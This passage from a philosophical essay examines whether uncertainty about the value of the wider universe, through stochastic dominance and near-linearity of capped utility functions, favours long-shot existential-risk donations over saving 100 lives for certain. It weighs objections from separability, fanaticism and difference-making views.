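Tarsney and Thomas's result for choices under risk requires certainty that the background is large enough, and they leave uncertainty about its size for later work. Shulman had pointed out that such uncertainty can undo the argument. An average utilitarian who isn't sure whether huge inaccessible populations exist, and who considers only what their own actions cause, should act as if those populations did not exist. Our choices can change the average far more if those populations don't exist, so that possibility dominates the calculation.

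The same thing happens with a capped total. Let L be ten billion again, and suppose B is equally likely to be zero or 10^18 lives. If B is zero, the 100 lives add about 10^−8 to utility and the long shot adds about 10^−9, as before. If B is 10^18, the long shot is about 100,000 times better than the sure benefit, but it adds only about 10^−19 to utility. Averaged over the two cases, the sure benefit adds about ten times as much utility as the long shot, just as it did with no background. It remains the better choice unless the donor puts the chance that B is zero below about one in 100 billion.

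But the donor can rule out an empty background, because a great many people have already lived and died. If the donor can be sure of background value equal to a trillion good lives, the long shot is worth at least 1,000 lives saved for certain, and more if the background is larger. It is then better than saving 100 lives for certain, however much more value the rest of the universe contains, so uncertainty about that value can't reverse the choice. A modest background that is certain to exist is therefore more useful to this donor than an enormous one that is only probable.

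## The case from uncertainty about the background

A donor who thinks B is equally likely to be zero or 10^18 lives should still save the 100 people. But if the donor's uncertainty is spread smoothly over an enormous range, the long shot can be better than the sure benefit on every utility function that rises with value. The donor then doesn't need to know whether utility has a cap, or where it is.

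### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney explains stochastic dominance with two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both tickets offer a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the Tails ticket offers any chance of $2. The Tails ticket therefore stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, even though it pays less if the coin lands heads.

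It is hard to find a reason to prefer the Heads ticket. Heads and tails are equally likely, so swapping the two faces on the Tails ticket doesn't change the chance of any payout, and after the swap the Tails ticket pays $2 where the Heads ticket pays $1. The Heads ticket offers an even chance of winning something, but so does the Tails ticket, with a larger prize. Tarsney thinks every such reason can be answered in the same way, because the dominant option is at least as likely as the dominated one to reach any given level of value.

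One option dominates another exactly when every expected-utility maximiser whose utility rises with value would choose it, however cautious or bold (provided their expected utilities are well defined). Buchak's risk-weighted theory also satisfies dominance. The original version of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose, did not, and Tarsney says a revised version replaced it largely for that reason.

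Almost everyone can accept the principle because it settles few choices on its own. For example, saving 100 lives for certain gives a better chance of saving at least 100, but the long shot gives a better chance of saving at least 101, so neither option dominates the other.

### How uncertainty creates dominance

In Tarsney's Basic Gamble, an agent can either do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. Considered alone, neither option dominates, because the gamble could turn out better or worse than doing nothing.

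Now suppose the total value also includes a background value B that the agent doesn't know. For any level x, the gamble can change whether the total reaches x in only two cases. If B is below x by at most 2, winning lifts the total to x or above. If B is at x or less than 1 above it, losing drops the total below x. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching x whenever B is more likely to be in the first range than the second.

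The lower stretch is twice as long, so it contains more probability unless the density of B rises very steeply around x. If the density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives, the gamble improves the chance of reaching any given level, so it dominates doing nothing.

Whether a background passes this test depends on its dispersion and its tails. Dispersion is how widely the probability is spread. Tarsney measures it by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A background has large tails if the percentage rate at which its density falls never exceeds some fixed limit as one moves away from the centre.

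A Laplace distribution, which consists of two exponential curves back to back, just meets this condition, because its density shrinks by the same percentage with every step outwards. Tarsney uses one centred on zero, with a 95% chance that B lies between −500 and 500 lives. Its density changes by at most 1.8% over three lives, so the Basic Gamble dominates easily. (Moving the centre would make no difference, because it would shift both options equally.)

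A normal distribution with the same 95% range fails because it gets steeper without limit. At about 31,000 lives below the centre, it becomes so steep that the gamble starts to reduce the chance of reaching x. The probability that B is that low is less than one in 10^3,000, but dominance requires that the gamble not reduce this chance at any value of x.

### Tarsney's two theorems

The Sufficiency Theorem extends this reasoning to any two options with finitely many possible payoffs. Leave the background out, and compare the options' chances of reaching each level of payoff. The first option's upside is its advantage in probability, added up over all the levels where it has the better chance. Its downside is its disadvantage, added up over the levels where it has the worse chance. The upside minus the downside is the difference in expected value. The first option dominates if

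upside ÷ downside > the largest factor by which the density of B changes over the range of payoffs.

In the Basic Gamble, the upside is 0.5 times two lives, or 1, and the downside is 0.5 times one life, or 0.5. The earlier factor of two is the ratio of the upside to the downside.

The theorem also fills a gap in standard decision theory, whose axioms don't require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving ten. The downside of choosing the 50% chance is a 0.01 lower probability of saving the first ten lives, or 0.1 expected lives. The upside is a 0.5 higher probability of saving the next 990, or 495 expected lives, so the ratio of upside to downside is 4,950. The density of Tarsney's Laplace background changes by a factor of at most 400 over 1,000 lives, which is less than that ratio. With that background, everyone who prefers saving more lives to saving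 fewer must therefore choose the 50% chance of saving 1,000.

Widening a large-tailed background brings the factor on the right closer to 1. The factor is about 1.15 for a Laplace background whose interquartile range is ten times the range of payoffs. So an option with a higher expected value than another will dominate it if the background is wide enough.

The Necessity Theorem limits this argument. Ignoring the background, there is a payoff level at which the first option has its largest advantage in probability. The option can dominate only if that advantage is greater than the most by which its downside reduces the chance of reaching any level of total value, with the background included. For a long shot, the advantage is at most p. If p shrinks while the prize grows in proportion, keeping the expected value the same, the advantage falls towards zero but the reduction caused by the downside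 does not, so the long shot eventually stops dominating.

Tarsney shows the effect by varying the Basic Gamble. It still has a 50% chance of causing one death, but it now saves lives with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. The table gives the value of p above which the gamble is better than doing nothing.

| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | For a risk-neutral agent | By dominance, with a Laplace background | By dominance, with a Cauchy background |
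|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25226 | 0.25969 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 | 0.0095 |

For the ordinary gamble, dominance requires nearly the same p as expected value does, even though the background is only a few hundred lives wide. For the larger prize, dominance requires a p 12 times as high as a risk-neutral agent would. With the Laplace background, raising the prize further would leave the p needed for dominance at about 0.0030 while the risk-neutral figure kept falling, so the ratio would be about 120 for a prize of 20,000 lives. The Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails than the Laplace but the same 95% range. It makes dominance slightly harder to achieve, so making the tails heavier doesn't help once they are large.

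### The Pascalian threshold

The same method works for the donor's choice. Pick a level x again. The sure benefit lifts the world to x if B falls short by no more than s. The long shot lifts it there if it succeeds and B falls short by no more than V. The long shot therefore gives at least as good a chance of reaching x when

p × Pr(B is short of x by at most V) ≥ Pr(B is short of x by at most s).

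Dominance requires this to hold at every x. The left side can never exceed p, however large V is, so the donor must think that no window of 100 lives has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing B. A donor who gives B = 0 a probability of one half is far from meeting that condition.

The middle half of B's distribution is spread over the interquartile range, so a window of length s has an average probability there of ½ × s divided by that range. Windows near the peak have somewhat more. Tarsney concludes that the Pascalian threshold, the probability below which no prize is large enough, is roughly

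s ÷ interquartile range of B.

With s = 100 and p = 10^−9, the interquartile range must exceed about 10^11 lives. Tarsney uses these numbers and finds it plausible but not indisputable that our uncertainty about the value of the universe is at least that wide.

The inequality has an exact solution for a Laplace background. The table shows the smallest p at which the long shot dominates saving 100 lives, for both of Bostrom's estimates of the future.

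| Interquartile range of B, in lives | V = 10^16 | V = 10^52 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^−7 | 1.4 × 10^−7 |
| 10^11 | 1.4 × 10^−9 | 1.4 × 10^−9 |
| 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^−11 | 1.4 × 10^−11 |
| 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^−14 | 1.4 × 10^−16 |
| Any, for a risk-neutral donor | 1.0 × 10^−14 | 1.0 × 10^−50 |

The exact size of the future doesn't matter as long as the future is much larger than the spread of the background. Dominance requires nearly the same choices as expected value only when the spread exceeds V, as it does for the smaller future in the fourth row. Tarsney considers a project that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10^−30. If the future holds 10^52 lives, the project saves 10^22 lives in expectation, but it dominates saving 100 people only if the spread is around 10^32.

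Tarsney presents the threshold as protection against Pascal's mugger, because once Pascal's confidence in the mugger falls below it, no larger promise can oblige him to pay. But Bostrom's story shows that this protection is weaker than it looks. There, s is one happy day and p is 10^−16, so s/p is 10^16 happy days, or about 3 × 10^11 lives of a century each. If Pascal cares about the total happiness in the universe, a background only a few times wider than the donor needs would oblige him to hand over the wallet. Tarsney is willing to accept results like this. He thinks that if a gamble that looks Pascalian turns out to be dominant, we have discovered a strong reason to take it rather than a fault in the principle.

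### A sharper test from economics

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) found the same phenomenon independently. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, they proved that if one gamble has a higher expected value than another, some independent background noise will make the first dominate the second. The noise can look ordinary. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, they use a mixture of 99% a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500 and 1% a distribution with heavier tails. They also show that adding more independent noise never undoes dominance.

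Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, worked out exactly how much noise is enough. Their test compares two numbers:

- The riskiness of a gamble X, an index that Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano introduced in 2008, is the positive number R for which the expected value of e^(−X/R) is 1. Someone whose absolute risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth is indifferent to the gamble if that risk aversion is 1/R. For an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, R is about $110.
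- The exponential size of a background measures how gently its lower tail slopes. It is 1 divided by the steepest rate at which the density rises, as a proportion of itself. For a Laplace distribution, it equals the scale, which is the distance over which the density falls by a factor of about 2.7.

Their Theorem 1 states that accepting a gamble with a positive expected value is dominant whenever the gamble's riskiness, R, is no greater than the exponential size of the background. The bound cannot be improved. R is about 2.1 lives for the Basic Gamble, so a Laplace background with a scale of 2.1 is enough, whereas the factor-of-two rule would require a scale of 4.3.

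Mu and colleagues list the standard deviation that is enough to make various even-odds gambles dominant:

| Gain / loss | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with wealth unable to fall below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 / $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,318 |
| $110 / $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| $550 / $500 | $7,784 | $9,983 | $23,525 |
| $1,100 / $1,000 | $15,568 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

The normal column depends on the extra assumption that the person has an average wealth of $100,000 and that the law protects them from ending up with less than nothing. Negative levels of wealth then don't count, which removes the part of the lower tail where a normal distribution becomes too steep.

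The donor's choice fits the theorem if we treat it as a gamble of its own. Giving up the sure benefit for the long shot means losing s with probability 1 − p and gaining V − s with probability p. The riskiness R therefore solves

(1 − p) × e^(s/R) + p × e^(−(V − s)/R) = 1.

When V is much larger than R, the second term is practically zero, so e^(s/R) = 1/(1 − p), and for small p that gives R ≈ s/p. For the donor, s/p is 10^11 lives. A Laplace background with that scale has an interquartile range of 1.4 × 10^11, which agrees with Tarsney's threshold.

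The calculation assumes that a future without catastrophe is certain to be good. Suppose instead that it has a 90% chance of being worth V and a 10% chance of being worth −V. Its expected value is still 0.8V, but solving the equation again with V at 10^16 gives a riskiness of about 0.46V, or 4.6 × 10^15 lives, which is roughly 46,000 times as large as before. Raising p hardly reduces it. The main obstacle is now the chance of a terrible future, rather than the sure 100 lives. Someone very worried about extremely bad totals would rather not take that chance unless the spread of possible background values is about as large as the spread of possible values for the future.

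### What this means for a capped utility function

If the long shot dominates, it has higher expected utility on every capped function that always rises, however low the cap. This holds even though, without a background, the long shot could never be worth more than ten lives.

The capped function used so far must be extended to worlds with more suffering than happiness. Let u(W) = W/(L + |W|), which approaches 1 for very good worlds and −1 for very bad ones, and let L be ten billion lives as before. With no background, the 100 lives add 10^−8 to utility and the long shot adds 10^−9. Now let B follow a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10^12 lives. The 100 lives make a noticeable difference only if B is within a few tens of billions of lives of zero, where the function is steep. That is unlikely, so on average they add only about 10^−10. But if the long shot succeeds, V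 is large enough to bring utility close to the cap for almost any value of B. The long shot therefore still adds 10^−9 on average, which makes it ten times better than the sure benefit.

A lower cap would not restore the case for the sure benefit, because it would narrow the steep part of the function and make B even less likely to fall there. The argument also covers functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which do not become straighter when the background is known to be large. Uncertainty about which part of the curve the world is on is enough, even if the function is not nearly linear over the stakes.

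All this applies only if utility depends on the total value of the world. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, a forum post about Tarsney's paper, points out that the argument may fail for someone who cares about the difference they personally make. If the cap applies to that difference, the donor is in the same position as if there were no background value.

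The more modest of Tarsney's two conclusions is an "add-on" to standard decision theory. People keep their own utility functions, but when uncertainty about the background is wide, people with different functions should make the same choice far more often than they otherwise would. Below the Pascalian threshold, their choices can still differ. A donor whose utility has a low cap may have to take the sure benefit, while a risk-neutral donor must take the long shot.

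The ambitious conclusion is that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options. If so, either choice would be permissible below the threshold, which matches the common intuition about Pascal's mugging. Tarsney argues that this theory also works better when expectations are infinite. Adding one unit to every prize in the St Petersburg game clearly improves it, and the improved game dominates the original, but both have infinite expected value.

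The ambitious theory rules out few choices when there is no background. A reader of the forum post gave the example of choosing between a certain loss of 10 units and a 50% chance of losing 10^20. Neither option dominates, so the theory permits the second, which the reader thought no rational person could choose. Tarsney accepts a similar freedom for a being who is alone in an otherwise valueless universe. A donor with a capped utility function can avoid the dispute whenever p is above the threshold, because the modest conclusion already determines the choice.

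### Thin tails and floors

Dominance fails if total value has a floor. If B cannot be lower than some minimum, saving 100 lives guarantees a total of at least that minimum plus 100, and the long shot does not. Mu and colleagues reply that only an extremely cautious person would turn down a very favourable gamble because of a negligible chance of doing slightly worse than that guaranteed total. Being certain of a trillion lives' worth of background value favours the long shot on a particular capped function, but it also sets a floor, so a donor who relies on that certainty cannot also appeal to dominance. Total value may have no floor, however, because suffering elsewhere in the universe could outweigh any amount of past happiness.

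A normal background fails for a similar reason, at levels so low that they are almost impossible. Tarsney replies that anyone who gives some credence to a theory with heavier tails has heavy tails overall, because the heaviest tail in a mixture eventually outweighs the rest. Even with thin tails, the argument fails only for people whose utility depends almost entirely on what happens at those extreme levels. With a normal background whose standard deviation is 10^12 lives, the capped donor would gain about 8 × 10^−11 from the 100 lives and 10^−9 from the long shot, so the long shot would still be much better.

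### Dependence between the background and the payoff

Both of Tarsney's theorems assume that B is independent of the choice and of what it yields. An example from the discussion of the forum post shows that dominance can fail without this assumption. One option gives a person 1 unit of welfare if a coin lands heads, and the other gives the same person half a unit if it lands tails. The first dominates. Now suppose that a second person receives 1 unit on heads under either option. The totals are 2 or 0 under the first option and 1 or 0.5 under the second. The second option now guarantees at least half a unit, so the first no longer dominates.

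The danger for the donor is that humanity's future may be good exactly when the rest of the universe is good, perhaps because the same facts determine whether intelligent life tends to flourish. In an extreme case, avoiding catastrophe would be worth V if B is above its median and nothing otherwise. The long shot could not dominate in that case, because it would not make the world more likely to reach any level of value below the median, while saving 100 lives would.

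Some dependence between the background and the payoff is harmless. One can count the part of the background that is linked to the payoff as part of the payoff, and ask whether the remaining, independent part is wide enough. But this may greatly widen the range of payoffs, so the independent part may have to be far wider than 10^11 lives.

### Narrow framing

If background risk has such a strong effect, people with large investments ought to accept small favourable bets, but they often don't. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of a US bank's clients, with median wealth over $10 million, in which 71% turned down a hypothetical even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. An investor with only $100,000 in an index fund faces annual returns with a standard deviation of about $15,000, well above the Laplace and logistic figures for that bet. Mu and colleagues conclude that such people either violate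 dominance or engage in narrow framing, judging the bet as if it were the only risk they faced.

Freeman (2016), in *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility*, cites evidence from experiments, surveys and investment portfolios that background risk tends to make people more cautious. Some of this is compatible with expected utility theory. Many common utility functions are "risk vulnerable", meaning that people who have them become more averse to other risks when they face an unfavourable background risk. In Freeman's model, wealth stays between fixed limits, so the background has no large tails and cannot make an otherwise undominated bet dominant. Freeman also describes people who don't combine the two risks. They first work out what the background is worth to them after each possible result of the bet, and then use those values to evaluate the bet.

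These are findings about how people behave, and Freeman calls combining the risks by the laws of probability "normatively appealing". For someone who maximises expected utility, evaluating the risks in stages gives the same answer as combining them. The evidence still suggests a reason to distrust the intuition in favour of the sure 100 lives, since people may form it by considering the donor's choice in isolation.

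### Undefined expectations

Background tails heavy enough to support dominance can also make expected utilities infinite, so they cannot be used to rank the options. The rescue team's function, 1 − 2^(−n), has a cap but no floor, and it falls exponentially as totals become more negative. Under a Laplace background with a scale of more than about 1.4 lives, its expected utility is minus infinity whatever the team does. Mu and colleagues use this to explain an apparent contradiction. People with exponential utility should ignore independent background risk, so no background should make them accept a bet they would otherwise refuse. But when the background is wide enough to make the bet dominant, the expected utilities of accepting and refusing are both infinite and cannot be compared. A utility function with both a cap and a floor always has a finite expectation.

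Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the problem is worse for risk-neutral people. Suppose civilisation spreads into many isolated clusters, each of which can found new clusters or die out independently of the others, and life in them might be good or bad on average. In a simplified version of this model, the chance that the future's value exceeds some enormous figure falls only tenfold when the figure rises a hundredfold. The good outcomes then contribute an infinite amount to the expected value and the bad ones an infinite negative amount, so the total is undefined. Giving the model any credence at all makes the expected value of every option undefined. Expected value theory then could not even rank two breakfast cereals as equally good when they have exactly the same effects on the future.

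This counts against expected value more than against dominance. A Laplace background has a finite expectation, and dominance doesn't use expectations anyway. If the future looks the same whether or not someone saves a child today, saving the child dominates. Wilkinson acknowledges that a suitably curved utility function would also solve the problem, but prefers to extend expected value theory. The extension ignores equally probable slices at the top and bottom of the distribution, calculates the expected value of the rest, and then lets the slices shrink to nothing. This implies that if the distribution leans towards good futures, any increase in humanity's chance of survival is worth more than any finite benefit today. Wilkinson also cites a later paper by Tarsney, *Expected Value, to a Point* (2025), among the arguments for risk neutrality in ethics.

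Wilkinson's model matters to the donor mainly because it includes terrible futures. Extremely good futures cannot bring the long shot below the Pascalian threshold, because the threshold applies to prizes of any size. But as futures get worse in this model, their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so the riskiness of the long shot is infinite. No Laplace background, however wide, would then make the long shot dominate saving 100 lives.

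## The case that distant value should not affect the choice

The arguments from near-linearity and from dominance both make the donor's choice depend on value that the donor cannot affect. Critics find this absurd. Some reject any theory of choice that lets distant value matter, which would rule out most capped utility functions. Others keep the cap but apply it only to the difference the donor makes, which leaves the rest of the universe out of the calculation.

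### Asteroids and ancient Egypt

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, imagines world leaders who ask experts whether a system for deflecting asteroids would be worth its cost. The leaders decide that it would, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from a region of the universe that is now out of reach created life on Earth, and that a vast number of those people had wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that, because the universe already contains so much value, the system matters much less than they had thought.

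Their reasoning looks like a mistake, and a capped utility function doesn't fully support it. Under the function W/(L + W), with L at ten billion lives, the discovery shrinks the utility of deflecting asteroids and of everything else the leaders could do with the money. It shrinks smaller benefits by a larger proportion, which is also why a larger background favours the long shot over the donor's 100 lives. Learning about the happy ancestors should therefore make the leaders keener on the asteroid system compared with other good causes, though it is still strange that the news should affect their choice at all.

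Population ethics has a similar problem, which Jefferson McMahan raised in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984. On the average view, creating a person with a moderately good life makes the world better if the ancient Egyptians and everyone else had worse lives on average, and worse if they had better ones. The objection is that someone deciding whether to have a child would then need to study Egyptology. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson traces this objection to a principle of separability: adding the same unaffected events to two outcomes should not change which of them is better. Together with a few other assumptions, the principle implies that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts.

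A capped function of total value passes this test because it always ranks the outcome with the higher total higher, however much background value there is. Background value matters only when the agent is choosing between risky options. An Egyptology objection to the cap therefore needs a version of separability that covers risk.

### How remote events can decide a choice

Beckstead and Thomas show how strange the dependence can become. Suppose a distant galaxy has a 50% chance of containing 10^24 happy lives and is otherwise empty, and nothing else of value exists. We can't affect that galaxy, but we can choose between two projects in our own:

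- The large project creates 10^36 happy lives with a probability of 50%. It succeeds exactly when the distant galaxy is full.
- The small project creates 10^24 happy lives with a probability of one in 20 trillion. It can succeed only when the distant galaxy is empty.

The large project is ten trillion times as likely to succeed and would create a trillion times as many lives. But if the distant galaxy is full, utility under the capped function is already within 10^−14 of its maximum, so the large project adds at most 5 × 10^−15 in expectation. The small project would take utility from zero almost to its maximum, so it adds 5 × 10^−14 in expectation, which is ten times as much.

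Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory gives a verdict like this in some case. They allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but they find this one deeply troubling. A defender of the cap can describe the small project as insurance against an empty universe. But choosing it means giving up an enormous amount of value, and by the same reasoning we should do so even though the small project almost certainly achieves nothing.

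The same problem arises in less exotic cases. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a much worse past. Suppose the world's total value is 10^14 lives if the records are right and 10^10 if they were falsified, which has a one-in-a-million chance of being true. With the same capped function, an extra life adds about 25 million times as much utility if the records were falsified. A project that helps one person in twenty, and only if the records were falsified, is then better than one that gives everybody the same benefit if the records are right. The cap therefore lets a tiny probability dominate the decision, which it was supposed to prevent.

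### Separability and recklessness

In its strongest form, separability for risky options requires that adding the same background to two options never changes their ranking, even if the background depends on the same events as the options. With the distant galaxy left out, the large project stochastically dominates the small one. Strong separability therefore requires the large project to be better with the galaxy included. The same reasoning rules out timidity in general, so a transitive theory that also respects dominance must be reckless. (Wilkinson's word for recklessness is "fanaticism".)

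Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) shows that this argument proves too much. In the example, a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and n is the number of flips. A separate bonus coin is then flipped. The table gives the number of happy lives that each of three lotteries creates.

| Lottery | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| G | 2^n | 2^n |
| X | 1 | 2 × 2^n − 1 |
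| Y | 2 × 2^n − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2 × 2^n | 2 × 2^n |

Suppose gambles X and Y each create one happy life with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4, seven with probability 1/8 and so on. Gamble G creates two, four, eight and so on with the same probabilities, so it dominates both X and Y. If strong separability holds, getting G both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than getting X here and Y there. But the two options create the same total number of happy lives in every outcome. Strong separability therefore contradicts dominance, at least if only the total number of happy lives matters. Russell adapts the proof from work by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, which Zachary Goodsell had applied to population ethics.

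Anyone who accepts dominance and cares only about the number of lives must sometimes let a lottery in a distant galaxy affect a choice made here. Russell thinks this should make us less confident in separability even in ordinary cases. The result is less damaging if a weaker version of separability still leads to recklessness. One candidate, which applies only to backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes, does lead to recklessness and is compatible with dominance. Wilkinson objects that this restriction looks arbitrary, since it would let our decisions depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game.

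Wilkinson's own version restricts separability to backgrounds that are independent of the options. The argument then needs three premises:

1. If one option stochastically dominates another, it is better.
2. Adding an independent background to two options, or removing it from them, does not change their ranking.
3. For any sure benefit and any probability, however small, some finite prize and some independent background make the long shot dominate the sure benefit.

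The third premise is a mathematical fact that follows from Tarsney's work on dominance. The first premise then implies that the long shot is better with such a background, and the second implies that it is also better without it. The same steps work for every sure benefit and every probability, so the three premises together imply recklessness.

The background in this argument can be imaginary. Wilkinson sets it in ancient Egypt, but the argument works even if nobody has the corresponding uncertainty about the real Egypt. It also works however small the donor's chance of success is, so the Pascalian threshold disappears. The same reasoning applies to any two options with different expected values, because some background will make the one with higher expected value dominate. The premises therefore lead to nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory.

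Russell's lotteries don't refute the second premise, because they all depend on the same coins. Wilkinson defends the premise by supposing that we learned exactly how good ancient Egypt was. Whatever the answer, we would face the same two options, with the same amount added to every outcome. If adding a constant never changes which option is better, we would rank the options the same way whatever we learned, so we should rank them that way before learning it.

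Someone with the function W/(L + W) can accept the last step but still think that adding a constant matters, because it changes how close the world is to the cap. Wilkinson ignores constants because he thinks betterness depends fundamentally on differences in value rather than on absolute levels. A defender of the cap thinks that levels matter too, just as Bernoulli's pauper and rich man have different reasons to buy the same lottery ticket. Wilkinson's argument shows the drawbacks of that belief, but it doesn't refute the cap using only premises that its defenders accept.

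### A cap that ignores a known background

Under some capped utility functions, adding a known number of lives to every outcome doesn't change how options rank. Russell gives the example u(n) = −2^(−n), which ranks options in the same way as the rescue team's function. The added lives multiply all expected utilities by the same positive factor. A version that bends more gradually is 1 − e^(−W/L), with L at ten billion lives. Under this function, the donor's sure benefit is about ten times as good as the long shot, whatever the known value of B. The function never becomes nearly linear, because it bends just as sharply at every level.

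The function causes trouble with bad outcomes because it must keep curving the same way as total value falls below zero, and so has no lower bound. For any bad outcome and any probability, however small, there is then some worse outcome so bad that we should accept the first for certain rather than risk the second with that probability. Russell proves a more general result: given dominance, a finite sure-thing principle and some assumptions about how outcomes compare, a theory that ignores known backgrounds must be reckless about gains or about losses. Anyone who accepts those assumptions can avoid both kinds of recklessness only by letting distant value count.

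### The amount of value and our uncertainty about it

Near-linearity and dominance depend on different facts about the background. Near-linearity requires a large B and a utility function that straightens as B grows, but B can be known exactly. Dominance requires uncertainty about B, though B can average zero. If the donor knows that B is exactly 10^18 lives, the long shot is better under W/(L + W) but doesn't dominate, and the 100 lives are still the better choice under the exponential function.

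Tarsney uses a story about Methuselah to explain why uncertainty should matter. Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist, and he has one choice to make, between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 years, with no years otherwise. The gamble offers 150 years in expectation, but Tarsney thinks Methuselah may reasonably choose either. If he chooses the 100 years, he can say he prefers to be sure of getting them.

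Suppose Methuselah also has a box containing a random number. After he chooses, the box will open and add that many happy years to his total, or unhappy years if the number is negative. The number comes from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000 years. The safe option now gives him only a 50% chance of at least 100 happy years, while the gamble gives him a 50.2% chance. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching every other total, so it dominates the safe option. A scale of about 1,600 years would have been enough for this. Methuselah no longer has his reason for playing safe, and Tarsney concludes that he should take the gamble.

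According to Tarsney, a utilitarian who is uncertain about the welfare of distant strangers is in the same position as Methuselah. The unknown years belong to other people, but utilitarians don't think that matters. I find this persuasive as a defence of dominance, although it doesn't answer the separability objection, because Wilkinson could reply that the gamble was already better before the box appeared.

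Russell discusses a different worry about uncertainty. If rationality requires only that we avoid dominated options, Methuselah could play safe if he knew the number in the box, whatever it was, so it seems odd that he must gamble merely because he hasn't looked. A person who maximises a utility function with both a cap and a floor never faces this conflict. If the gamble has the higher expected utility before the box opens, there must be some numbers that would make it the better choice if Methuselah knew them. Reckless theories have more trouble, because they imply that whatever finite prize someone wins in one St Petersburg game, a second, independent game would have been better, even though the two were equally good beforehand.

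Tarsney and Thomas's convergence results suggest another reply to the Egyptology objection. In their extinction example, the amount worth giving up for survival on the average view rises from 2 to almost 20 million as the background grows, which is the kind of dependence critics object to. But once the background outnumbers the future by 1,000 to one, this amount is very close to its limit, and adding more lives with the same average welfare can hardly change it. The capped function behaves in the same way. If L + B is 100 times V, doubling L + B raises the value of the donor's long shot only from 9.9 million lives to 9.95 million. In a very large world, further discoveries about how much value it contains would hardly ever change a decision. This makes the objection less important in practice, but critics can still object in principle that the theory gives sensible answers only because the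 universe happens to be large.

### Capping the difference one makes

A donor can avoid all these questions by applying the utility function to the difference their choice makes, compared with doing nothing. The long shot is then better only if

p × [u(V) − u(0)] > u(s) − u(0).

Background value, B, does not appear in this calculation, so no discovery about distant galaxies can move the donor to a straighter part of the utility curve. Utility is nearly linear in V only if V is small compared with L. If L is ten billion lives, the long shot is worth at most ten lives, so the donor should save the 100 people.

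In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) think many donors reason in roughly this way. They describe Evie, who has $1,000 to give. Reducing extinction risk offers her the higher expected value, but perhaps only a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction. She prefers a global health charity because she doesn't want her money to achieve nothing. Greaves and colleagues point out that she is averse to risk in the difference she makes. Aversion to risk in the total value of the world might instead strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes.

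Their main objection is that such preferences violate stochastic dominance. The table adapts one of their examples, in which a fair coin decides the outcome and total value is measured in billions of lives.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Steady | 20 | 10 |
| Swap | 10 | 21 |

Swap dominates Steady, because each gives a 50% chance of a total of 10 billion lives, and Swap's other outcome is 21 billion instead of 20 billion. But Steady adds ten billion lives either way, while Swap adds none on heads and 21 billion on tails. If the donor caps the value of the difference they make and L is ten billion, Steady has a utility of 0.5 and Swap has about 0.34. Replacing the 21 billion with any larger number would still leave Swap below 0.5, so the donor would turn down an arbitrarily large improvement to the world because it would come only on tails.

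Greaves and colleagues also show that people with these preferences can defeat their own cause. Rio and Renzo can each save two lives for certain while causing some small harm, or take a gamble that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed, so if both men gamble, they will save four lives and do no harm. But if each is sufficiently averse to making no difference, both will choose the safe option. Together they will still save four lives, but they will also cause harm, so the world will certainly be worse.

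The donor's choice can have the same structure on a much larger scale. Suppose there are a billion possible catastrophes, exactly one of which will happen, and a billion donors who can each prevent a different one. If they all do so, humanity is certain to survive, with a future of 10^16 lives. If they each save 100 people instead, they save 10^11 lives and lose that future. Donors who apply the cap only to the difference they each make would all save the 100. Donors who share a capped function of total value can avoid that outcome, because once the others are preventing catastrophes, each has good reason to do the same.

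### Defences of a local cap

Greaves and colleagues conclude that pure benevolence cannot produce these preferences, but they don't claim that having them is always wrong. A person may also want their life to be meaningful, and actually helping someone may contribute more to that than funding a tiny share of a vast success. This could justify the donor's choice to save the 100 people as a personal project. It is a weaker defence for a donor or large foundation whose stated aim is to do as much good as possible.

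A forum post, *Better difference-making views*, tries to repair the theory instead. One option is to sort each option's outcomes before comparing them, so that it no longer matters which outcomes occur in the same state. In the coin example, this would pair 10 with 10 and 20 with 21, making Swap the better option. Another is to stop treating inaction as the default for every comparison. The post warns that most of these views let the ranking of two options depend on whether a third is available. They could also support risky bets on the long-term future even more strongly than risk neutrality does. And any repair that restores dominance makes background value affect the choice again, because the long shot dominates the sure benefit once uncertainty about the background is wide enough.

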